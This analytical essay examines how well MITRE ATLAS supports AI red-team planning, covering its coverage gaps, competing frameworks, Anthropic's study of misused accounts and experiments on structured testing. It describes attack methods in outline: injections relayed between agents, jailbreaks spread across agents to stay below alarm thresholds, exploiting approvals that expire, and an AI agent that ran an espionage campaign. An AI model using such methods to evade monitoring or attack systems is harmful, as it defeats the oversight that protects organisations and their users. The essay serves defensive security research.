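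Analysts can label the whole chain of an attack only after a full investigation. The insurer might first notice the bumper attack as a strange outgoing email in the mail server's log, which doesn't show why the assistant sent it. The analyst can label that step AML.T0086 and mark the earlier ones as unknown. Adding AML.T0051 because prompt injection is the usual explanation would make the report look complete, but the developers might then look for a malicious document when the real cause was a tampered email tool.

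## Which behaviour the ATLAS matrix leaves out

Analysts can agree on an identifier only if ATLAS has one for the behaviour they found. Missing entries affect planning too, because a team that takes all its tests from the matrix won't test anything the matrix omits, however carefully it records its exclusions.

Critics mostly complain that ATLAS has too little on AI agents that work together, though some also want it to cover harmful content. Some of these complaints were already out of date when the critics made them. The complaints are easy to check because MITRE's data file gives a creation date for every entry.

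### Attacks between AI agents

Suppose the insurer adds two more AI agents. The claims assistant now sends a summary of each claim to one agent, which estimates the repair cost and sends the estimate to the other, which prepares the payment. A fraudster could deceive the payment agent without contacting it, by writing a sentence that the claims assistant copies into its summary.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* compares how well 16 frameworks, including ATLAS, cover threats to multi-agent systems. The researchers wrote an 86-chapter description of how such systems work and used a generative AI model to search it for threats. The model produced about 1,700 candidates, which a certified specialist in AI agents reviewed for plausibility. The researchers scored each framework on a three-point scale against each of 193 main threats in nine categories, such as memory poisoning,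 data leakage and abuse of the trust between agents.

The expected average score was at least 2, but no framework reached majority coverage of any category. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the source of the ASI codes, had the highest overall coverage at 65.3 per cent, so ATLAS scored lower. Across all 16 frameworks, the weakest category was non-determinism, the tendency of an agent to act differently when given the same input, with an average score of 1.231. Data leakage was the next weakest at 1.340. No framework covered five of the threats.

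The percentages probably overstate coverage, because the scale seems to run from 1 to 3 and a framework that covered no threats would still score 33 per cent. On that scale, OWASP's 65.3 per cent would be an average of 1.96, or about 48 per cent of the way from no coverage to full coverage. That would explain how OWASP could score so high, as the best framework, when none had majority coverage of a category.

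The low scores are also partly due to how the researchers built the list. They told the model to explain why each threat differed from the documented risks to single AI systems. This avoids repetition but also excludes much of what ATLAS covers well, so a low score doesn't mean that ATLAS misses most attacks on AI.

A more serious weakness is that a model can write plausible threats much faster than anyone can test them. The researchers are still searching the literature to learn which threats attackers have used and which are only theoretical. In ATLAS, by contrast, even the lowest maturity grade means somebody has made the technique work in research.

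Some of the threats are still worth a planner's time:

- An approval window shows "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a live database directly.
- A system carries out any request that nobody has reviewed within two hours, so the attacker submits one on a Friday evening.
- An attacker spreads 100 jailbreak attempts over 45 agents. Each agent sees two or three, too few to raise an alarm.

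ATLAS treats human approval mainly as a mitigation (AML.M0029) and has no technique for exploiting an approval that expires. It mentions spreading requests out only as advice to defenders, in the mitigation on query limits (AML.M0004). The insurer's planner should ask what happens to a payment that no claims handler reviews in time. That question takes almost no effort to ask, and it is useful whether or not any attacker has tried to exploit an expiring approval. The 193 threats are better as a source of such questions than as a measure of how complete ATLAS is.

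### Complaints that the data file contradicts

ATLAS has tactics for command and control, in which an attacker sends orders to a compromised system, and lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one system to another. MITRE created the Command and Control tactic on 11 April 2024 and the Lateral Movement tactic on 27 October 2025. In a gap analysis drafted in March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wrongly stated that ATLAS excludes both.

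The draft also proposed new techniques numbered AML.T0090 to AML.T0095. MITRE had given all six numbers to other techniques by 5 November 2025. If the Alliance worked from a copy of ATLAS from early October 2025, that would explain the missing Lateral Movement column and the clashing numbers, but not the claim about command and control.

In the July 2026 release, however, the Lateral Movement column contains only three techniques and their sub-techniques: Phishing (AML.T0052), AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) and Use Alternate Authentication Material (AML.T0091), which covers material such as stolen access tokens. None specifically covers one agent passing malicious instructions to another, as in the fraud against the payment agent. The nearest entry, for prompts that copy themselves (AML.T0061), is under Persistence. So although the Alliance was wrong about the matrix, it had a point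 that ATLAS has little on this subject.

The matrix covers Command and Control better. Three of the tactic's four techniques use an AI service or agent as the channel for the attacker's orders, and two of those three existed before the draft.

MITRE narrowed another possible gap on 30 March, three days after the draft, when it created AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) and a supply-chain sub-technique for agent tools (AML.T0010.005). Readers of any gap analysis should therefore check its date against the current release before adding tests to a plan.

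Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, make broader criticisms. They compare ATLAS and other frameworks with one that they developed at the network equipment company Cisco, and their own gets a "Yes" in every row. Here are five of their verdicts on ATLAS beside what it contained at the time:

| Subject | Cisco's verdict, December 2025 | Contents of ATLAS in December 2025 |
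|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | No | Jailbreaks and broad types of harm, but no list of harmful subjects; Cisco has 25 categories |
| Multiple agents, and tools | No | About a dozen techniques on agents and their tools, but little on agents that attack each other |
| Multiple media | No | Deepfakes and physical attacks on face recognition, but nothing on splitting an attack between, say, an image and its caption |
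| Supply chain | Partial | Compromised data, models, software and container registries; agent tools came in March 2026 |
| Life cycle | Partial | Six phases attached to the mitigations, none of them for retirement |

The second verdict is hard to justify. By the end of November 2025, MITRE had entries on using an agent's tools to steal data, collect passwords and destroy files. A "No" might be fair for multiple agents, but the row also covers tools.

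Chang and colleagues also object that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls, which is true only if "prescribe" means "require". ATLAS had 35 mitigations at the time, most of them with specific advice, but MITRE doesn't tell organisations which ones they must adopt.

The complaint that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of looking ahead is accurate, but many users would call that a strength. A team with eight days for testing has good reason to start with attacks that are known to work. Some of the 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques in Cisco's framework, such as unauthorised legal advice, could still suggest tests that ATLAS would not. If the claims assistant told an injured claimant not to bother with a lawyer, the insurer could have a serious problem even without an attacker, and ATLAS was never meant to cover problems of that kind.

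### What a count of techniques misses

Even a complete list of techniques would leave out how an attacker combines them. The best evidence on this comes from ATT&CK and from attacks that people carried out with AI.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give the full results of Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques and mapped them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of scores for the threat posed by the user, the AI model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

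The number of techniques an account used was a weak guide to its risk score. The correlation between the two was 0.27, which squares to about 0.07, so differences in the number of techniques account for roughly 7 per cent of the variation in risk scores.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Technique counts alone would not have shown this change, because the median account used 16 techniques in both halves.

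The choice of techniques was more informative than their number. Of the 832 accounts, 54 used Claude for lateral movement, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A matrix can therefore help an analyst recognise a dangerous attacker, provided the analyst looks at which techniques are marked.

#### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by an attacker it calls GTG-1002. The attacker broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques under 13 tactics. The number of techniques was nearly twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

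The attacker stood out for how it used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which it connected to ordinary tools for testing network security. Claude Code ran the commands, examined the results and decided what to do next, from the first reconnaissance to the theft of data. ATT&CK version 18 had identifiers for the individual steps but none for an AI that chooses and links them.

All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but that doesn't show whether ATT&CK misses anything important. Guru and colleagues had selected accounts with enough detail to map and then looked for techniques in the summaries, so a high figure was almost guaranteed. They think ATT&CK did miss something important in the case of GTG-1002.

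The correlation of 0.27 also needs some caution, because Anthropic designed the risk score and one of its three parts is how much the model contributed. An account that lets Claude run a whole attack will score highly on that part, however few techniques it uses. A different measure of harm, such as the amount of money stolen, might correlate more strongly with the number of techniques.

#### Consequences for red teams

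Counting techniques gives each one the same weight and leaves out the order of the steps, their speed and who decides what to try next. These limits apply to any matrix, including ATLAS.

Suppose two teams test the insurer's assistant for the same eleven techniques. The first team tries them one at a time over eight days. The second gives an AI agent the goal of obtaining another claimant's file and leaves it running overnight. The agent reads each refusal, rewrites the next email and switches to attachments or photographs when a route fails. Both teams could mark the same cells in the ATLAS matrix, but only the second would find out whether anyone at the insurer notices 400 malicious emails sent overnight. A team should therefore record whether a person or an AI agent ran the attack, and how long it took.

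Anthropic's study doesn't show that ATLAS has the same gap as ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues didn't map anything to ATLAS, and GTG-1002 used AI to attack organisations' networks, whereas ATLAS mainly catalogues attacks on AI systems. One ATLAS entry from January 2026, Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103), comes fairly close to what Guru and colleagues want. It covers attackers who launch an agent inside the victim's environment, give it tools and let it make some of its own decisions, but GTG-1002 apparently ran Claude Code on its own machine.

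The complaint about ATT&CK may also be partly out of date, because MITRE has added AI-enabled techniques since the study. Guru and colleagues had asked for a more ambitious change, with new categories that cut across the existing ones and describe how autonomous an attack is. Their proposal makes sense because autonomy can be a feature of the whole attack, and a single extra cell in the matrix wouldn't show which other steps the AI had carried out alone.

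### From published attack to catalogue entry

ATLAS users can reply that MITRE fills gaps quickly. It now publishes monthly releases, and the data file includes techniques or sub-techniques added in January, March, April, June and July 2026. In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE turned several attacks into case studies within days. It has also added three of the four Command and Control techniques since late December 2025.

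However, MITRE can add an attack only after it learns about it, and writing the entry takes time. Comparing an entry's creation date with a source it cites gives a rough idea of the delay:

| ATLAS entry | Source it cites | Source published | Entry created | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Service API (AML.T0096) | Microsoft's report on SesameOp, malware that received its orders through an OpenAI service | 3 November 2025 | 24 December 2025 | 51 days |
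| Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) | FBI warning about fake voices of senior US officials | 15 May 2025 | 22 April 2026 | 11 months |
| Call Chains (AML.T0084.003) | Research paper on flaws that let attackers run code through applications built on language models | September 2023 | 30 March 2026 | 2 years 6 months |

These three entries have sources with clear dates, but they aren't a representative sample. The true delay may be longer, because attackers can use a method for months before anyone publishes it, and users may have received the entry after its creation date.

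A team can sometimes test a behaviour that lacks its own entry under a broader technique. MITRE added the general phishing technique in October 2023, so a team could have tested fake voices under that identifier long before the sub-technique existed. SesameOp is a better example of a real gap. A company that planned its tests from ATLAS alone in early December 2025 would have had no entry for malware that hides its commands in the normal traffic of an AI service. Anyone who had read Microsoft's report a month earlier could have added a test by hand.

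Planners should therefore read the threat reports published since the last release. They need to list any attack without an identifier separately, because the Navigator has no cell for it. This reduces the delay but doesn't help with unpublished attacks, for which the team has to depend on its system diagram and its own ideas.

Keeping up with new ATLAS entries isn't much work. Between September 2025 and July 2026, ATLAS gained a net 66 techniques and sub-techniques, or about seven a month, which a planner could read in an hour.

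### Remapping old results

Changes to existing entries take more effort to handle, because they can make old labels wrong. Suppose that in June 2026 the claims assistant quotes false repair prices that it looked up with a pricing tool, and the team labels the finding AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110). On 31 July, MITRE edits that entry and adds three sub-techniques.

The right label now depends on where the false prices came from. If the tool itself was malicious and generated them, the finding belongs under the new sub-technique for poisoned responses (AML.T0110.002). If a legitimate tool returned false prices that somebody had put in its database, it belongs under AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099). The assistant's reply would look the same in both cases, so if the team didn't keep the tool's records from June, it may have to repeat the test before correcting the label.

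Identifiers can also disappear. Earlier releases used AML.T0019 for publishing poisoned datasets and AML.T0058 for publishing poisoned models, but the July 2026 release contains neither. Both now seem to fall under Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), which MITRE created on 31 July with sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools. A program that looks up an old identifier in the new file will get no result, and a dashboard might silently drop a finding labelled with it.

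Frequent editing also leaves some mistakes. The entry on using a stolen web session cookie (AML.T0091.001) refers readers to AML.T0103 for the theft of the cookie, but AML.T0103 is Deploy AI Agent. The correct identifier is AML.T0113. A tool that builds attack paths from these links would send an analyst to the wrong technique.

A script can find most of the results that need attention by comparing the old and new data files. It should compare the descriptions rather than the modification dates, because most techniques in the July 2026 release have the same date, 27 May, and MITRE is unlikely to have rewritten them all on one day. A script that relied on the dates would flag nearly everything for the insurer to check.

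The insurer has only forty findings, so it could review the affected ones after each release. A security company with thousands of old reports could remap only those it still uses in counts or comparisons, and leave the rest with their original labels as long as each report states its ATLAS release.

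## Whether planning from a taxonomy makes red teams find more

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing red teams that plan with ATLAS to red teams that plan without it. The claim that ATLAS widens testing therefore rests on practitioners' experience, individual cases and research on other taxonomies.

Comparing old red-team reports wouldn't show whether planning from a taxonomy helps teams find more. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of case studies and research papers, found that each exercise covered only a limited set of weaknesses and that some reports left out some of the findings or the costs. If a team using ATLAS found more weaknesses than a team without it, the first team may just have had more time.

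An exercise at a security conference in October 2024 came closer to testing this. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes how two teams attacked office software using six categories from a NIST list of AI risks, then assessed how useful the categories were. The red teamers were among the 30 top scorers in an earlier exercise, so their opinions carry some weight. But both teams used the categories, so the exercise can't show what they would have found without them.

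### Spread, number and severity

"Finding more" can mean that a team's findings are spread more evenly over the taxonomy, that it finds more distinct weaknesses, or that the weaknesses it finds are more serious. A team can improve on one of these and get worse on the others.

*ASPIRE* (2026), which presents an automated search for prompt injections against AI agents, measures spread with the Gini-Simpson index. This is the probability that two findings drawn at random belong to different categories. If `p1` is the share of findings in the first category, `p2` the share in the second, and so on:

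`D = 1 - (p1^2 + p2^2 + ...)`

Suppose one team reports five weaknesses in the insurer's assistant, one in each of five categories. Its index is 0.80. A second team reports 50 weaknesses, with 46 in one category and one in each of the other four. Its index is 0.15, although it found ten times as many weaknesses in the same five categories. The formula doesn't include severity, so the first team would score 0.80 even if all five of its findings were trivial.

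The index still serves its purpose in *ASPIRE*, which is to show whether a few easy attacks have used up most of the search. But weaknesses often cluster, because a developer who forgot to check one input has probably forgotten others. When time is limited, a team that spreads its attacks evenly by moving to the next column after its first success will miss the rest of the cluster. On the other hand, the next column might contain a serious weakness that nobody would otherwise have looked for. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

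### Penetration tests with and without a list

The most informative experiment concerns ordinary software. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of testing OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. For the systematic tests, students and researchers wrote and carried out 131 test cases based on an OWASP list of security requirements. For the exploratory tests, 62 students each spent three hours attacking the system however they liked. The researchers then removed duplicates and mistakes from the students' 484 reports.

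| Measure | Systematic tests | Exploratory tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distinct weaknesses | 37 | 185 |
| More severe weaknesses | 32 | 165 |
| Categories of the OWASP Top Ten, out of a possible nine | 9 | 7 |
| Gini-Simpson index over those categories | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Weaknesses found per hour | 0.69 | 2.22 |

The index is a calculation from the published counts, and the hourly rates come from a separate comparison of student teams.

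The systematic tests spread their findings more evenly across categories, but the exploratory tests found five times as many weaknesses. The share of more severe weaknesses was about the same, at 86 and 89 per cent. Judging the methods by the categories they reached would therefore have favoured the one that found far fewer weaknesses. The list was still useful, because it led testers to 11 weaknesses that no other method in the study uncovered, including the only one that let an attacker make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf.

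The five-to-one ratio may not hold for ATLAS, for several reasons. Injection flaws, where the system runs commands that an attacker has entered as data, account for 119 of the 185 exploratory findings. Without them, the totals are 66 for exploratory tests and 32 for tests from the list. The students also did the exploratory tests at the end of their course, when they knew the system well and had already written tests from the list, so the results don't show what people would find if they had never seen the list. Finally, the OWASP list sets out what a secure system should do, whereas ATLAS describes what attackers do.

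Elder and colleagues were following up an earlier study by Austin and colleagues, which had the opposite result. In the earlier study, systematic tests found 136 weaknesses across three medical records systems, and exploratory tests found 13. Only one person did the exploratory testing on two of the systems. The test plan also mattered, since 58 of its 137 test cases concerned logging and auditing, and 99 of the 136 weaknesses were logging failures. A team that plans from a list is likely to find many of the kinds of weakness the list emphasises. ATLAS now has many entries about AI agents, so it might help a team testing one agent more than a team testing how three agents work together.

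### Checklists and threat-modelling methods

A catalogue might also seem to help only because it comes with an instruction to look for attacks. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, separated the two effects. They randomly assigned 150 developers to four groups and asked them to review 160 lines of code with two planted weaknesses. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method.

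| Instructions | Developers | Found the logged passwords | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Review it for security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Review it for security with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Review it for security with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Telling developers to look for security problems made a large difference. Neither checklist significantly improved on that, even though both contained items that pointed to the planted weaknesses. Red teamers already know that their job is to attack, so they presumably have most of that benefit before they open ATLAS.

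However, the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the checklists. Both weaknesses were also well known, and many developers who missed MD5 said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it. An ATLAS entry that explains an unfamiliar attack, such as delayed execution, could help a tester more than a short checklist question. The experiment planted only two weaknesses, so it couldn't measure the spread or severity of findings.

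Experiments on threat modelling are less helpful. Several concern STRIDE, a Microsoft method that sorts threats into six types, such as tampering and denial of service. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), participants drew a diagram of a home monitoring system and listed threats, and their answers were marked against a prepared list. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) summarises earlier results. Teams that applied STRIDE to each interaction between components did better than those that applied it to each component. In another study, people who drew attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps, identified more threats than those who wrote misuse cases, but the difference was not statistically significant.

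Some of these results may not hold up when repeated. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which a visual method did better than a textual one, and a repeat in which the two were equivalent. All these studies compare one structured method with another, so they don't show whether a team would do as well with no structured method. They also count threats that people wrote down, which nobody had to exploit.

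### Structured red teaming of language models

Researchers began similar work on language models in 2024, using models that are now well out of date. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 people randomly generated instructions for attacking a chatbot. The instructions specified a rule to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, a type of use such as entertainment, and sometimes a demographic group to target. The testers chose their own topics and produced 8,360 conversations.

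The attacks were spread fairly evenly over the combinations of race and gender, apart from a few groups for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. Across subjects in general, the *STAR* conversations were more concentrated than those from two older exercises with looser instructions. The researchers sorted samples from all three into 20 clusters, and the three largest clusters contain 56 per cent of the *STAR* conversations, compared with 52 per cent for an exercise by Anthropic and 43 per cent for one at the DEF CON hacker conference. The *STAR* testers followed their instructions and concentrated mostly on gender, race and medicine. Weidinger and colleagues intended this, but it gave them control over the subject of the tests rather than greater breadth.

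The random combinations revealed that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, a pattern that did not appear when the researchers looked at race or gender alone. But no second group attacked the same chatbot without the instructions, so there is no way to tell whether the instructions helped people find more weaknesses or more serious ones. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that detailed instructions may prevent specialists from using their expertise, and suggest offering them as inspiration instead.

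Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, automated the search for attack prompts using a grid that crosses ten categories of risk with ten styles of attack. In each round, a language model takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it for another, for example by turning a role-play about planning a crime into a misspelled request about fraud. The target model answers the new prompt, which replaces the one already in that cell if a third model judges the new answer less safe. After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the 100 prompts worked against two Llama models.

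The spread is even because the grid keeps one prompt for each cell. The number of distinct weaknesses is unclear, since a single fix might block all ten prompts in a row of the grid. The judging model compares severity only within a cell, so its judgments don't show whether the search found worse problems overall. Samvelyan and colleagues compared their method with two simpler versions, but both used the same categories. The comparison shows the value of adapting a prompt from one cell for use in another, but not what would happen without a grid.

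Later systems have changed how they search for attacks more than how the results are compared. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps many prompts in each cell. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) tries to train an attacking model to succeed more often without making its prompts more alike, a known side effect of such training.

*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) contains a small example of the same trade-off. One elaborate attacking agent found five real attacks in three minutes, all of the same type. One group of simpler agents found three attacks and another found two, but each group found two types. The result is only suggestive, because there were so few attacks and the agents differed in quality.

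These systems are hard to compare because each has its own categories. *AutoPI* (2026), which uses the PIAtlas taxonomy to guide attacks on AI agents, says recent work lacks a fixed, shared set of injection techniques to measure against. Google's red-teaming system for Gemini 4, for instance, rewards new ways of manipulating the model, but Google hasn't published the categories or any coverage figures. A shared list would make it easier to compare the range of techniques each system covers. Comparing the number and severity of the weaknesses they find would still require attacks on the same target.

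### A study that would answer the question

Suppose researchers recruit 40 teams of two and give each team its own copy of the insurer's claims assistant for five days. They pair teams with similar experience and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair receives ATLAS. Every team gets the same system diagram and tools, and the same instruction to find the most harmful weaknesses. Teams with ATLAS have to read it within the five days, so that the comparison includes the time reading takes away from testing.

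Experienced red teamers can't forget what they already know about ATLAS, so the researchers should also match teams on how well they know it. They should record whether teams not assigned ATLAS look it up anyway or get ideas from it through an AI assistant.

Before the study starts, the researchers plant twelve weaknesses. Six match ATLAS techniques and six do not, such as a payment that goes through if nobody reviews it in time. If all twelve matched ATLAS techniques, the study would favour the teams that had ATLAS. Planting weaknesses lets the researchers calculate the share that each team finds, but real systems also have other weaknesses, so the researchers should count any of those they can reproduce. Elder and colleagues' counting rule would be useful because it treats two findings as separate only if developers could fix one without fixing the other, so a team gains nothing by rewording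 the same attack.

Judges then rate the severity of each weakness without knowing which team found it. They need a scale fixed in advance, because Elder and colleagues adjusted some severity ratings after seeing the results. Judges are bound to disagree sometimes. In *STAR*, the raters' agreement on whether the chatbot had broken a rule was only 0.50, where 1 is perfect. When two raters differed widely, a third read their reasons and gave another rating, and the same procedure would work for severity.

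Somebody adds ATLAS identifiers only after the judging, using the same rules for both groups. If the teams labelled their own findings, those with ATLAS might appear to have found a wider range of problems just because they knew more of the labels. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that maps findings to ATLAS automatically after an attack, so this step needn't take long, though a person should check the labels.

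The researchers should report the spread, number and severity of findings separately. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for automated attacks, and also measures false alarms, reproducibility and novelty. The proportion of attack attempts that succeed would be a poor substitute. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out that this rate varies between sessions and can mislead when the test messages don't suit the application, such as when a banking chatbot is tested with questions unrelated to banking.

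The results would bear on the three positions as follows:

| Result | Position it favours |
|---|---|
| Teams with ATLAS find more weaknesses, or more serious ones | ATLAS widens testing in a way that matters to the system's owner |
| Teams with ATLAS only have a more even spread | ATLAS improves the coverage figure, and its main value may be as a common language |
| The groups find much the same | ATLAS is mainly a common language, if it is worth using at all |
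| Teams without ATLAS find more serious weaknesses | Red teams should start from the system, as Microsoft's does |

A mixed result is quite likely. Teams with ATLAS might find more of the six weaknesses that match the catalogue and fewer of the other six. The insurer's choice would then depend on which losses it fears most. A third group could plan from the diagram first and read ATLAS afterwards. If those teams did best, the order of planning would matter more than whether a team used the catalogue.

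The main obstacle to testing this is the amount of red teamers' time a study would take. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level, a study needs about `16 × (s/d)^2` teams in each group. Here `d` is the difference between the groups in the average number of weaknesses found, and `s` is the standard deviation of that number among teams within a group. If `s` is 4, detecting a difference of about 3.6 weaknesses takes 20 teams in each group, and detecting a difference of 2 takes 64. Even the smaller study would take 400 working days.

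AI agents could run the comparison hundreds of times for much less money, with ATLAS included in the instructions for half of the runs. The result would apply to automated red teams, which many companies may soon use for this work. It might not apply to people, who get tired of reading a long list and may stop thinking of their own ideas once they have a list.
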